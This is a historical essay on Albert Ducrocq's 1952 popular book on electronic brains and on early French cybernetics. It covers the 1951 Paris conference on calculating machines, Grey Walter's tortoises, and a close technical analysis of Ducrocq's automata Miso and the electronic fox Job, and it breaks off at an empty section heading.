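# Albert Ducrocq's "Appareils et cerveaux électroniques" (1952) and the idea of the electronic brain

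## Calculating machines and talk of electronic brains in France, 1948–1951

*Appareils et cerveaux électroniques* ("Electronic Devices and Brains") is a popular book by Albert Ducrocq, a French electronics specialist and science writer, published by Hachette in Paris in 1952. "Electronic brain" (*cerveau électronique*) was then a popular name for an electronic calculating machine, now called a computer. Writers also used it for the control circuit of an automaton, a machine that moves about and reacts without an operator. The name was in French print by 1947, when the physicist Léon Brillouin and his colleague Pérès used it as the title of an article in the magazine *Atomes*. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) lists the article among the few French texts on the subject at that date. The subject grew quickly over the next four years. The new science of cybernetics arrived from America,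 a newspaper raised the prospect of government by machine, and builders of machines met brain specialists at a large conference in Paris.

### How a calculating machine worked

Older desk calculators stored numbers in the positions of toothed wheels. Electronic machines instead used electronic tubes, glass valves that amplify an electric current or switch it on and off. They were faster because no heavy parts had to turn. A tube is most reliable when it has only two states, conducting and not conducting, so many designers, though not all, used binary, which writes numbers with only the digits 0 and 1. The places in a binary number, read from right to left, count ones, twos, fours and eights rather than ones, tens, hundreds and thousands. Six is written 110, meaning one four, one two and no ones.

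To add 110 and 111, the machine adds the columns from right to left, as a child does at school. The ones column holds 0 and 1, which make 1. The twos column holds 1 and 1, which make two, or 10 in binary, so the machine puts down 0 and carries 1. The fours column holds two 1s plus the carried 1, which make three, or 11, so it puts down 1 and carries 1. The eights column has only the carried 1. The result is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

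A circuit can add two binary digits using only "and" and "not". It sends a carry if both digits are 1, and puts down a 1 if they are not both 1 and not both 0. If a carry comes in from the right, the circuit repeats these steps to add it. The British mathematician Albert Uttley made the general point that every comparison a machine can make comes down to those two ideas. His abstract was printed in *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951), the papers that the CNRS, the French state research body, handed out at the Paris conference.

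The machine also needs a sequence of orders. Eduard Stiefel of the Zurich polytechnic gave an example in the same papers from the Z4, a machine built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse. To multiply the numbers in places 13 and 17 of the memory and store the product in place 47, the user keys in "read 13", "read 17", "multiply", "store in 47", and the machine punches these orders into a strip of 35 mm cinema film. The strip then goes through a reader and controls the calculation automatically. The Z4 used 2,200 relays, which are switches that a current opens or closes, and took 2.5 seconds to do a multiplication. ENIAC, an American machine with tubes, did 5,000 additions a second. Addition is easier than multiplication, but ENIAC was still far faster.

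The newest designs stored the orders in memory beside the numbers, instead of reading them from a tape during the calculation, so the machine could reach any order immediately and even change it. EDSAC, at Cambridge in England, worked this way. The memory could be a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stores digits as magnetised spots. Andrew Booth of Birkbeck College in London described one that held 512 numbers of nine decimal digits, in a machine with only about 275 tubes.

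### Cybernetics and the machine for governing

Engineers themselves used the word "memory", which made it easy to compare their machines with the brain. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the comparison into a science. During the war he had tried to build a device that would predict an aircraft's path so that a gun could aim ahead of it. According to Barbara, in *La place de la neurophysiologie dans les débuts de l'intelligence artificielle*, Wiener had trouble getting the device to work, and consoled himself that it offered a new way to conceive of intelligence, as a function that either wires or nerves might perform. He gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

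The central notion of cybernetics is feedback, which means sending information about a system's result back to its input so that the system can correct deviations. In his 1952 article *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique*, the physicist Louis de Broglie used the example of a steam turbine. When the turbine runs too fast, the balls of its governor swing outwards. Their movement, which uses almost no energy, partly closes the steam valve, and the turbine slows to its normal speed. A servomechanism, a powered mechanism that carries out a weak command signal, usually corrects itself on the same principle. The body also uses feedback to keep its temperature and blood pressure steady, which is why physiologists took an interest.

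French readers had early access to this work. In 1947 the Paris publisher Hermann persuaded Wiener to write *Cybernetics*, which came out in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948, in English only. On 28 December Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, reviewed it in *Le Monde* under a headline containing the phrase "machine à gouverner" (machine for governing). Triclot counts the review among the very first articles on the new calculating machines in the French general press.

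Dubarle thought the arrival of calculating machines was probably a bigger event than the atomic bomb. He grouped them with reading machines for the blind, machines that sort records, gun predictors, machines to run a bank or the postal cheque service, and chess-playing machines. All of them, he wrote, gathered and processed information, and could deliver decisions as well as knowledge. He imagined a machine that could collect the facts about production and markets, allow for people's average reactions, and work out the best move with the new mathematical theory of games. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every game. Its opponents would have to choose between ruin and cooperating with its plan, without the state using any force. Dubarle left open whether such a machine would serve good or ill, though he also pictured a world in which the masses enjoyed a statistical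 happiness that any clear-sighted person would find worse than hell.

The argument depends on its "suppose", since hardly any machine of the new type existed in 1948, and none in France. Triclot points out that Dubarle's family of machines mixes very different devices and leaves out the idea that mattered most later, a single machine that can do any of these jobs given the right instructions. Dubarle soon moderated his view. In September 1950 the Catholic-leaning review *Esprit* ran an issue on cybernetics. Its editor, Albert Béguin, opened it by writing of "thinking machines" and "the age of robots", and warned of an inhuman city out of Kafka where the only joy would be to see everything working well. Dubarle wrote in the same issue that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. That year a young engineer, Robert Vallée, founded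 a cybernetics society, the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, which both Dubarle and Ducrocq joined.

### Berkeley's argument that a machine can think

The French quarrel was largely about power. In America, meanwhile, Berkeley (1949), a consultant on calculating machines, argued in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* that machines can think. Nobody can watch a living brain closely enough to tell how it adds 2 and 3, so Berkeley defines thinking by the kind of behaviour we call by that name. In Berkeley's examples, a person thinks when adding 12 and 8, when comparing a signpost with the destination to choose a road at a fork, and when using a map to find a house in Kalamazoo. The last example involves storing information and referring to it, which Berkeley takes to be the basic operation of all thought. Machines do each of these things. The calculator at Harvard adds two 23-digit numbers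 in three tenths of a second, and one from Bell Laboratories can test whether a number is bigger than 3 and choose its next step accordingly.

Berkeley's conclusion that machines can think follows if and only if "think" means handling information in a reasonable way, which is a broad sense of the word. His first example of a machine that adds is an ordinary desk adding machine, which few people would say thinks. He is stricter about the term "mechanical brain", which he keeps for machines that pass information automatically from part to part and flexibly control the sequence of their own operations. He also admits that the machines are not alive, and that he says "memory" instead of "capacity to store information" partly because it makes the subject vivid. A reader who takes thinking to include awareness, or the invention of something new, can accept all of Berkeley's facts and still reject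 his conclusion.

### The Paris conference of January 1951

The conference on calculating machines and human thought, held from 8 to 13 January 1951, took up both the engineer's question and the philosopher's. Its organiser was Louis Couffignal, who ran the mechanical calculation laboratory of the Institut Blaise Pascal, the CNRS's calculating centre. *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle* (Mouyssinat, 2019) gives the attendance as 268 people from 11 countries, with 38 papers. *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* (Brock, 2021) reports that one participant, Alwin Walther of Darmstadt, counted 259 names on the printed list of members, 184 of them from France and 40 from Britain. Ducrocq is not on that list, although another science journalist, Pierre de Latil, is. Ducrocq may still have attended, because members could invite guests to single sessions.

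De Broglie chaired the first section, which dealt with the machines themselves. Couffignal showed a pilot model that could extract square roots and calculate sines. He disliked the large memories of the American machines and wanted a calculation to run like a well-organised office, with several parts of the work done at once, so his machine had no stored orders. The firm building it went bankrupt in 1952, and the full-size version never appeared. The second section, under the engineer Albert Caquot, covered mathematical problems suited to such machines. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge spoke there about EDSAC. According to Carpenter's *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* (2018), his was the only talk on what an electronic digital machine had already achieved. The proceedings record no discussion of it. Carpenter attributes the meeting's meagre results largely to the failure to see the importance of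 stored orders, though he acknowledges that this judgement owes something to hindsight.

The physiologist Louis Lapicque chaired the third section, on machines, logic and the nervous system, which included demonstrations of automata. Gonzalo Torres Quevedo demonstrated a chess player built by his father Leonardo, an electromechanical device of the early 1920s that plays king and rook against a human opponent's lone king. It registers the positions of the three pieces and makes the move its builder's rules prescribe, always reaching mate, though not by the shortest route. It lights a lamp after an illegal move and stops playing after the third. Gonzalo told the conference that such machines only appear to act with discernment. He thought a machine that played a whole game at average strength was practically impossible, whereas Wiener had written that one could be built.

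Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, brought his homeostat to the conference. Its four linked units represented a brain and its surroundings, and each had a needle that was meant to stay near the centre. If a needle strayed too far, the machine kept switching to new internal settings, which could be random, until it found a set that brought the needles back. If an operator altered the "surroundings", the "brain" would find a new set. Ashby argued that calculating machines and brains should be expected to differ in construction, because the machines exist to obey orders and brains exist to keep a body alive. He did not offer the homeostat as proof that the two were alike. Lapicque attacked him sharply as soon as he had finished, saying that the homeostat was a very poor likeness of the human brain. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch was uneasy about the conference's title. He said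 that brains are calculating machines, but that the calculating machines people have made "are not yet brains".

### Grey Walter's tortoises

The "artificial animals" of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist from Bristol, were small wheeled electric vehicles that the press called tortoises. Walter wanted to show that rich behaviour may depend less on the number of parts in a brain than on the connections between them. He gave each tortoise just two active elements, both electronic tubes, along with a light-sensitive cell, a motor for driving and another for steering. He describes the consequences of this in his abstract in the CNRS papers.

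When there is no light, the tortoise keeps moving and scans its horizon. When the cell detects a lamp, the scanning stops and the tortoise drives towards it. Near the lamp, the light exceeds a certain strength, the steering motor starts again, and the tortoise swerves away and circles. Between two equal lamps it visits first one and then the other, so it never gets stuck halfway like the donkey in the old puzzle that starves between two bales of hay. If the tortoise hits something, the contact turns its amplifier into an oscillator, and it alternately pushes and turns until it has moved the obstacle or got past it. The oscillation continues for about a second afterwards, and light does not affect the tortoise until it stops.

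The tortoise needs no extra decision-making device to recharge. As its battery runs down, the circuit can no longer make it swerve away from strong light, so it runs right up to the lamp, where it can connect to a supply of current. The most striking behavior Walter reported was what he called recognition of self. The tortoise carries a pilot lamp that works with the steering circuit. In front of a mirror, the cell detects the lamp's reflection, which puts the lamp out. The signal then vanishes, steering resumes, the lamp comes on again, and the cycle repeats. Two tortoises facing each other set off a similar flicker. The term "recognition" overstates this behavior, but the abstract also explains the mechanism.

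With two or three more tubes, a tortoise could learn in the sense that Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell. The circuit adds up the times a neutral signal coincides with one that already produces a response. After enough coincidences, the neutral signal produces the response by itself. The memory is an electrical oscillation that fades within minutes unless further coincidences renew it. Barbara saw this as the scientific point of the project, because Walter had a theory of learning but little mathematics and used the tortoise in place of equations.

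### What de Broglie granted the machines

The tortoises and the chess player led to discussion of the limits of machines, and Mouyssinat quotes some of the exchanges. Georges Boulanger, a professor at Mons in Belgium, asked whether a machine might one day become conscious of itself. A participant named Salet replied that the question had no scientific meaning, and that no machine could be called intelligent until there were machines that could invent and build others. When someone suggested that a machine shows imagination if it meets conditions its designer never foresaw, Boulanger asked whether an engine that has broken down is also showing imagination.

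De Broglie's opening speech had been more general. As Carpenter summarises it, he distinguished exact calculating machines, in the tradition of Pascal's adding machine of the 1640s, from analogue machines. Analogue machines represent a problem by a physical process that obeys the same equations, and give approximate answers. He then compared the nervous system with both servomechanisms and mathematical machines. Carpenter suspects that the organisers may have drafted the speech for de Broglie.

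De Broglie states his view more fully in his 1952 article. He concedes that the machines do difficult calculations faster and more reliably than a brain, that they have a kind of memory, and that, because these calculations are operations of logic, one can say "in a sense" that the machines have logical faculties. But he argues that their speed and reliability come from their being automatic, and that for the same reason they do only the work they were built for and lack the creative urge to go beyond what is already known. Above all, he says, they are not conscious of their own existence, and he finds thought inconceivable without such consciousness. His point about creativity is at least an observation about the machines of his day, but he asserts the point about consciousness without argument. Neither point counts against Berkeley, whose sense of "think" did not require creativity or consciousness.

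In a speech of June 1954, *Déduction et induction dans la recherche scientifique* (reprinted 1991), de Broglie set a different limit on machines. He accepted that they can deduce, but very much doubted that they could reason inductively, from analogy and intuition to a new principle. Uttley had already told the 1951 conference that a machine could perform a simpler kind of induction. Given digits that mark which properties each object in a finite set has, the machine can find the properties that all the objects share. Uttley considered it an act of scientific faith to extend such a law to objects that nobody has yet observed.

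## The book of 1952: author, contents and reception

Ducrocq's *Appareils et cerveaux électroniques* came out in 1952, the year after the Paris conference. It is a 177-page volume in Hachette's series Bibliothèque des Merveilles ("Library of Marvels"). Hachette started the series in 1864, under the editor Édouard Charton, to explain science, technology and the arts to readers with no special training, including young people. One of its early volumes was a book on astronomy by the astronomer Camille Flammarion.

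At 177 small pages, the book is short for one that covers both electronic devices and electronic brains. Berkeley's *Giant Brains* has 270 pages, and *Introduction à la Cybernétique* (1953), by Latil, the science journalist who had been at the Paris conference, has 333. Ducrocq can hardly have described the construction of any one machine in much detail.

### The author in 1952

Ducrocq turned 31 in 1952. He was born in Versailles, the son of a colonel in the colonial infantry, and went to school there. He studied in Paris at the faculties of science and of letters, and at the École libre des sciences politiques, a private college for politics and administration. These details come from a French Wikipedia biography copied in *The Ducrocq family of cybernetic animals were named “Miso”*, a page on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo. The biography mentions no degree and no post in a laboratory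 or industry.

He was already an experienced author. His first book was *Les armes secrètes allemandes* ("German secret weapons"), according to a friend's memoir in the Société astronomique de France's *Centenaire Albert Ducrocq* (2021). Two more followed in 1948. *Les armes de demain* ("The weapons of tomorrow") has 244 pages and was published by Berger-Levrault, a publisher with many military titles. *Les horizons de l'énergie atomique*, on the prospects of atomic energy, has 279 pages and appeared in Calmann-Lévy's series Science et humanité. Each book covered a technology that the war had advanced and that the public had only just heard of, and electronic brains were another. Cybernetics was also linked to weapons, since Wiener had started from the aiming of anti-aircraft guns, though nothing shows that Ducrocq came to the subject that way.

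Unlike most popular writers on the subject, Ducrocq also built automata, and he belonged to Vallée's Cercle d'études cybernétiques. It is unclear whether the book draws on his own machines, because he may have written it before he built any. De Latil, in a passage that Cyberneticzoo reproduces, dates the first automaton to 1952, while the artist Joost Rekveld, in *philidog, miso and more vehicles*, dates it to 1950. The library record of the book gives the year but no month.

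### Evidence for the contents

No text, preface, table of contents or bookseller's description of the book is readily available, so it is not known how Ducrocq explained the machines, what he meant by "brain" or what he thought machines could not do. The evidence of its contents consists of the title and the three subject headings ("cybernetics", "electronics" and "servomechanism") under which the French defence ministry's libraries catalogue it.

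The adjective *électroniques* in the French title applies to both nouns, so the subject is electronic devices and electronic brains. *Appareil* is an everyday word for almost any apparatus, from a radio set to a laboratory instrument. The title can mean either that brains are one more kind of device, perhaps the most impressive, or that they are something different.

It also leaves open whether Ducrocq meant calculating machines, the control circuits of automata or both. The heading "servomechanism" gives slight support to automata, since a calculating machine doesn't need one, but Ducrocq could just as well have covered servomechanisms in the part on devices. None of the three headings mentions calculating machines. This is only weak evidence that he left them out, because cataloguers often give a book only a few headings, and a French book on electronic brains that ignored calculating machines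 would have been unusual in 1952.

The word "brain" in a title is weak evidence of what an author thinks machines can do. Berkeley put it in his title and argued that machines think. Alston Householder, a mathematician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, called an article "Brains: Electronic and Otherwise" in the January 1953 issue of *The Computing Machinery Field*, an American magazine that Berkeley edited. Householder wrote that people who work with these machines know very well how limited the machines are "in intellect", and that a human brain has to direct them. Most of the article is a complaint about American schools. Ducrocq could have held either man's view, or used the phrase because readers knew it. The publisher may also have influenced the title.

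The catalogue headings give a fair idea of the field of Ducrocq's book but are a poor guide to its argument. The catalogue puts both his book and de Latil's under cybernetics, but adds "thinking machine" and "artificial thought" only to de Latil's. This difference does not show that Ducrocq kept to engineering and left the philosophical question to others. A cataloguer could have taken at least one of the extra headings straight from de Latil's subtitle, *La Pensée artificielle* ("Artificial thought"), while Ducrocq's title offered no such phrase.

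Ducrocq's other writings cannot show what the 1952 book says. In an undated account of his automata, reprinted by Cyberneticzoo, he mentions "calculating machines" and "electronic brains" as if they were separate things, and he also speaks of the brain of an automaton. This usage would fit the book's title, but the account is a different text, and he may have made his terms more precise as he built more machines.

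### Reviews and listings

Berkeley's magazine published lists of new books, so it is a natural place to look for signs that Ducrocq's book was noticed abroad. The list of January 1953 does not include it. The five entries are Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, John Diebold's *Automation*, a report of a seminar on the science of organisation, a new journal of computing and logic, and a report by American actuaries on the use of computers in life insurance. Each has a comment of one to three sentences, such as the one describing Ashby's book as "profoundly important" and "lucid even if not easy". An entry for Ducrocq would have been closer to a listing than to a review, so it would have shown that somebody knew of the book, but not necessarily that they had read it and formed an opinion.

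Ducrocq's absence from the January list means little, because *The Computing Machinery Field* listed works that had come to its editors' attention and asked publishers to send or lend a copy. The magazine had just over 600 paying subscribers at the end of 1952, and Hachette had no strong reason to send an introductory book in French to New York. The editors did know something of France, since their directory of firms includes the punched-card company Bull and the Société d'Electronique et d'Automatisme, but all five works on the January list were in English. Ducrocq could also appear in an earlier or a later list. The October 1952 issue had mentioned 15 publications, which the editors did not plan to repeat, and they went on listing books after the magazine had become *Computers and Automation* (1954).

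The French reception was the one that mattered for a book in the Bibliothèque des Merveilles, but it remains an open question. Reviews are most likely to be found in the popular science magazines *La Nature* and *Science et Vie*, the electronics monthly *Toute la Radio*, and *Le Monde*, which had given Dubarle's review of Wiener a lot of space. Their issues from 1952 to 1954 could show whether critics took the book seriously, mentioned it briefly or ignored it. It is also unclear whether the book was translated.

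Ducrocq did attract notice in those years as a builder of automata. De Latil described one of them and the materials Ducrocq had used. Gaumont, the film company, has footage of three others. An October 1957 article in the magazine *Atomes*, transcribed by Rekveld, credited Ducrocq's electronic foxes and Grey Walter's tortoises with opening new paths in the making of electronic animals. Neither de Latil's passage nor the *Atomes* article mentions a book by Ducrocq, which is unsurprising since both are about machines, but they suggest that people associated his name with the machines he built.

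### From robots to space

In 1953, a year after the Hachette volume, Ducrocq published a longer book with Julliard, *L'Ère des robots* ("The age of robots"), which later readers have gone back to instead. It has 287 pages, with photographs. Rekveld found it "very odd indeed" and describes it as extremely optimistic, with little regard for the past. According to its jacket flap, humanity proper appeared only in the eighteenth century, apart from a few astonishing forerunners, and before that the planet was populated by children. Ducrocq discusses colour vision as a superfluous luxury, the periodic table as a system of memory, and the universe as a universal machine. Towards the end he proposes a universal language that would classify every notion and give it a binary number, and then turns to art made by machines.

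Rekveld notes that seventeenth-century philosophers, including Leibniz, had attempted such languages, and that Ducrocq was apparently unaware of this. The friend who wrote the memoir for the Société astronomique de France reread the same book and found a search for transcendence that reminded him of the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Both were writing decades later, Rekveld with amusement and the friend with devotion, and both thought the book went far beyond robots. The shorter 1952 book, which Ducrocq wrote for a different publisher and an established series, may not have the same scope.

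Ducrocq kept writing about cybernetics for at least another decade. He published a general introduction, *Découverte de la cybernétique*, in 1955, followed by *Logique de la vie* (1956), which, judging by its catalogue headings, extended the subject to biology and philosophy. He wrote about space in *L'Homme dans l'espace* ("Man in space", 1961), which the memoir dates to just after Yuri Gagarin's flight that April, and returned to cybernetics with *Cybernétique et univers* (1963), subtitled "the novel of matter". By his own account to the same friend, his passion for space was older than any of his books and went back to an exhibition at the Palais de la Découverte, the Paris science museum, shortly before the war.

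The public knew Ducrocq mainly for his work on space. He founded the weekly *Air et Cosmos* with Jacques Morisset, wrote on science for *Le Figaro*, and commented on space flights for the radio station Europe 1. He also created the Cosmos Club de France, a society for young enthusiasts, which was officially launched in a cinema on the Champs-Élysées in December 1963. According to a friend, who heard the story second-hand and had watched the first Moon landing on television in Pennsylvania, Ducrocq leapt up in the studio that night in July 1969 and shouted that man had walked on the Moon.

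Ducrocq died on 22 October 2001, aged 80. In a tribute of a few sentences, the French space agency, CNES, recalled that he had covered the space era from the first Sputnik onwards and was the only French person to interview Gagarin. It said that his voice had accompanied all the great moments of space exploration and that he had interested young people in space through his club. CNES praised in general terms his great knowledge of science, but did not mention cybernetics, automata, calculating machines or any of his books. A space agency would naturally remember him as a space journalist, so the omission is not a judgement on his other work.

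But mathematicians left out the same things. Jean-Michel Kantor's 2002 obituary in the *Gazette* of the SMF, the French mathematical society, covers space, *Le Figaro* and Ducrocq's steady support for mathematics. The only book it names is an introduction to mathematics he wrote with André Warusfel in 2000. The Wikipedia biography calls him a pioneer of cybernetics but adds that he is much better known as a journalist and science writer.

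The friend who wrote the memoir collected Ducrocq's books. In the days after Ducrocq's death, he searched antiquarian booksellers' websites for titles he still lacked, including *Les armes secrètes allemandes*, which he called a relic impossible to find. He names eight of Ducrocq's books in the memoir, but not *Appareils et cerveaux électroniques*. The earliest of the eight on cybernetics is *L'Ère des robots*.

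## Ducrocq's electronic animals and his definition of an artificial brain, 1952–1954

In the undated account of his automata, separate from his 1952 Hachette book, Ducrocq explains what a machine needs to count as an artificial brain.

The account is mainly about a finished electronic fox named Job, the fifth of Ducrocq's machines. Rekveld noticed the insides of fox number five on the cover of Ducrocq's *L'Ère des robots*, so the fox existed in some form by 1953. Ducrocq also writes that transistors as small as a gramophone needle can be expected tomorrow, which would have sounded odd much later in the decade. He probably wrote the account in 1953 or 1954, though a somewhat later date is possible. The heading of a robot-history page dates the whole family of machines to 1951-54.

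### Miso and the disc that added up turns

Ducrocq's first automaton was called Miso, from the Greek word for hatred, because it avoided whatever came near it, even an object in its maker's hand. De Latil says that Ducrocq built it at Versailles in 1952 from Meccano, a metal construction toy, and could easily have turned it into a "Philo" that was attracted to the same objects. De Latil's date is more reliable than Rekveld's date of 1950 because de Latil was writing at the time.

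Miso sensed objects the way a mine detector does. It had twelve metal plates around its rim, and Ducrocq called these plates *papilles* (papillae). When a hand or any other body came close to a plate, the current in an electronic tube changed enough to work a relay. The plates could detect anything except a perfect electrical insulator. As Miso moved, it used the five or six plates that faced forward. If they sensed an obstacle, Miso stopped and turned on the spot until it found a clear direction. Three of its wheels were at the corners of a triangle, and the fourth, which drove the machine, was in the middle. Chains kept all four parallel.

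Later versions had contacts that closed when the machine bumped into an insulating object, and a feeler that kept it off steep slopes. But Ducrocq was most interested in what he called an "organ of decision". When one of Grey Walter's tortoises hit something, its steering motor always turned in the same direction. Ducrocq gave Miso's steering motor a reversing switch, controlled by a metal disc, so that it could turn either way. Each turn moved the disc in the same direction as the turn, and at the next obstacle Miso turned towards the side with the smaller total. If it had turned 50 degrees right at the first obstacle and 30 degrees left at the second, the disc stood 20 degrees to the right, and Miso turned left again at the third. In Ducrocq's words, the animal "does not like" turning, and a right turn is a bad memory for it.

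He then complicated the rule by making every turn, whatever its size, move the disc by the same extra amount. He called this a *prise en charge*, the French term for the fixed charge at the start of a taxi ride. In his example the extra amount is 10 degrees, so right turns of 15, 20 and 15 degrees count as 25, 30 and 25. Their total of 80 outweighs a single left turn of 60, which counts as 70. Ducrocq gives only the totals, but the four turns could occur in the order below, in which Miso obeys the rule at every step.

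| Turn | Disc without the extra 10 degrees | Disc with the extra 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 15° right | 15° right | 25° right |
| 60° left | 45° left | 45° left |
| 20° right | 25° left | 15° left |
| 15° right | 10° left | 10° right |
| Next turn | right | left |

The extra charge changes the choice at the fifth obstacle because the number of turns now matters as well as their size. Ducrocq called this a "habit", but a habit usually makes an action more likely with each repetition, while the charge on Miso's disc makes it less likely.

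"Decision" is a better name, provided it means only that Miso can turn right at an obstacle on one occasion and left at the same obstacle on another, depending on its earlier turns. Ducrocq went further and saw in the disc "an embryo of personality". The disc keeps only a single total, so very different histories can leave it in the same position, and Miso will then choose the same side.

### Reflex and cerebral act

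Ducrocq says that giving his machines a memory led him from the reflex to what he called the cerebral act. He defines a reflex as an action that a perception triggers automatically. His human example is the spinal reflex, which does not involve the brain. His mechanical examples are Grey Walter's tortoises and an electric dog by Henry Piraux of the Philips company. The dog appeared at a Paris radio show in 1929, according to a passage by de Latil that Rekveld quotes in *a cybernetic zoo*. Each of its eyes was a light-sensitive cell that controlled one motor. If an operator lit one eye, the dog turned towards the lamp, and if both were lit, it came straight ahead. About 50 centimetres from the lamp, relays cut the current to the motors. The dog responded the same way however often the operator repeated the test.

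A cerebral act depends on both what the animal perceives now and what it has perceived before. Ducrocq thought that a machine would be an elementary model of a true artificial brain if it made every decision by combining present sense impressions with stored memories.

This definition does not require calculation, language or consciousness, nor does it require the memories to improve the decision. A machine whose past experience made it behave worse would still qualify. Miso's disc arguably meets the definition already, since a present obstacle and a total from the past together determine the turn.

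Ducrocq overstates the contrast with the tortoises. Even the basic tortoise ignored light for about a second after a collision, so its recent past affected what it did. His contrast holds only if such a brief after-effect does not count as memory.

### How the fox decided to walk

Job, Ducrocq's electronic fox, was a tricycle weighing 4 kilograms, with a single front wheel that both steered and drove it. Its head sat on an insulating neck above that wheel and could sweep through 180 degrees. At any moment the battery powered either the driving motor, which moved the fox, or the head motor, which let it scan its surroundings while standing still. The tubes and relays that Ducrocq called the fox's brain switched the battery between the two motors. He gave the fox five senses.

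| Sense | Device | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Two light-sensitive cells with blinkers | First tube |
| Hearing | A simple microphone with an amplifier | First tube |
| Orientation | A variable resistor in the neck, set by the position of the head | Second tube |
| Touch | Contacts in the head | The switch itself |
| Smell | A metal plate in the muzzle, like one of Miso's papillae | A separate relay, which could also work the switch |

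Some of these names overstate what the fox could sense. Its "smell" detected nearby objects by their electrical effect, not their odour. Its "orientation" was only the angle of its head to its body, so it gave no information about the fox's position in the room. Ducrocq's claim about sight is more careful. A single cell can respond in the same way to a weak lamp nearby and a strong lamp far away. He argued that two cells with blinkers would respond differently to the two lamps, giving the fox some perception of depth.

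Touch had priority over sight and hearing. A walking fox has to stop if someone puts an obstacle in front of it, so the contacts worked the switch directly. Ducrocq considered this the fox's reflex.

Sight, hearing and head position worked together. The currents from the two tubes passed through the same relay, which responded to their total. When the total reached 1 milliamp, the relay closed and the fox walked. The relay opened again only when the total fell to 0.50 milliamp, and the fox then stopped to explore.

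Suppose the fox is already walking and sees a light that leaves 0.51 milliamp in the relay. The relay stays closed because the current is still above 0.50, so in Ducrocq's terms the animal has "decided" to walk. A faint sound can briefly push the current below 0.50 and open the relay. When the sound stops, the current returns to 0.51, but the fox does not start walking again because the relay needs 1 milliamp to close. At 0.75 milliamp, the fox continues whatever it was already doing, whether walking or exploring. The relay therefore has a small memory, although Ducrocq does not describe it as one.

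He calls this combination of three senses a complex operation that reproduces judgement. The circuit does resemble judgement in that no single sense determines the result, so the same light can keep the fox walking in a quiet room but not in a noisy one. But the fox cannot consider why a sound matters, or whether it matters more than the last. The tubes add up currents, and the relay compares the total with a fixed limit. A refrigerator thermostat makes the same kind of comparison with one input, and few people would say that it judges the temperature. The two extra inputs make the fox's behaviour richer, but they hardly turn the comparison into a judgement.

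### Integrative memory and the "caractériel"

Ducrocq considered memory the most important element of a cerebral act and distinguished two kinds. A recording, such as a gramophone record or a magnetic wire, stores a series of signals and reproduces them in the same order. An integrative memory keeps the combined effect of past events but loses their details. He compared it to a surface that starts flat and is dented a little by each event. He suggested that a person's mentality is the shape left by all the dents, after the person has forgotten the details of the events that made them.

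This is a reasonable picture of how experience can change someone without leaving a particular memory, but it describes human memory as a whole poorly, because people also remember single events, often in order and in some detail.

To give the fox an integrative memory, Ducrocq added a small motor called the *caractériel*, or character unit. He connected it in series with the motor that swept the head, so it could run whenever the fox stopped to explore. As it ran, it turned a variable resistor, which changed the voltage on an auxiliary grid in the second tube. A high voltage let current through the tube even when the main grid would have blocked it, while a low voltage stopped the current. The perceptions that made the fox stop therefore also changed how it responded to later ones.

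If a light sets the relay current at 0.51 milliamp and a faint sound reduces it by 0.02, the current falls to 0.49, the relay opens, and the fox stops. While the fox explores, the caractériel runs and might raise the second tube's contribution by 0.05. Once the fox is walking again, the same light would give 0.56 and the same sound would reduce this to 0.54, so the fox would keep walking. If the caractériel had instead lowered the contribution by 0.05, the light would have given only 0.46, too little to keep the fox walking even in silence. Ducrocq says that the fox will not behave in the same way from one day to the next, because it will have "lived" in the meantime.

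Ducrocq did not want the caractériel to run all the time. Three contacts could affect the circuit that short-circuited it. One depended on the caractériel itself, which stopped after running for a set time. The second depended on the fox's movement through a rear wheel, and the third on the relay for "smell". While the caractériel was off, he said, the fox's character was fixed and only its mood could vary. The mood came from the battery. Its voltage dropped as it ran down or when the motors drew a lot of current, and this drop also altered the second tube.

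The position of the fox's head determined how much the past influenced it. The second tube was most sensitive when the fox looked straight ahead and least sensitive when its head was turned fully to one side. Ducrocq concluded that a fox looking ahead relied mainly on its memory and a fox looking sideways mainly on its perceptions. He compared this with human temperaments, which he thought ranged from the hedonist to the contemplative.

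The caractériel fits his definition of integrative memory, since it keeps an effect of past events but not the events themselves. But it is much simpler than a surface with many dents. The resistor has one position at a time, so the fox's whole past is recorded as a single number, which depends on how long the motor has run. If a light and a sound each make the motor run for two seconds from the same starting position, they leave the same trace. The fox cannot learn that a certain sound comes before an obstacle, whereas Grey Walter's learning circuit could connect one signal with another.

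The fox also doesn't learn from its mistakes. In Ashby's homeostat, the outcome determined when the settings stopped changing. In the fox, the caractériel turns whether or not stopping was useful. Experience changes the fox, but nothing in the circuit makes it better at finding its way around a room.

"Character" is perhaps the fairest of Ducrocq's three labels, if it means a lasting tendency to respond strongly or weakly. The tubes of an old radio also respond differently as they age, but the fox's own perceptions help cause the change in its responses. The word is misleading if it suggests motives or a personality, because the caractériel only adjusts the fox's sensitivity.

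### Interrupted perception

Ducrocq also wanted the fox to perceive the world at intervals. He believed that the human brain works in isolation most of the time and takes in new information only 10 to 12 times a second. He thought this was why people see separate pictures when a few pass each second, but continuous movement when more than about a dozen do. He explained similarly why people hear a rapid series of noises as one sound. He offered no evidence that a single rhythm in the brain causes both effects.

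In the fox, one contact closed after every three turns of a rear wheel and another after every six. When both were closed, the circuit cut off all perceptions and started the head motor and the caractériel. The perceptions returned when the head met an obstacle at the side or reached the end of its sweep. Ducrocq says that the fox then saw the world with a fresh mind, because the past counted least when the head was fully turned. The analogy with the brain is loose, because the brain's supposed rhythm depends on time, while the fox's interruptions depended on the distance it travelled and a new one could not begin while it stood still.

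He also mentions in passing that green and red bulbs on the fox's head let it "speak" a binary language, and that he had wanted to give it a cell for imagination. He does not explain how either worked, so they add little to his case.

### The foxes in the dining room

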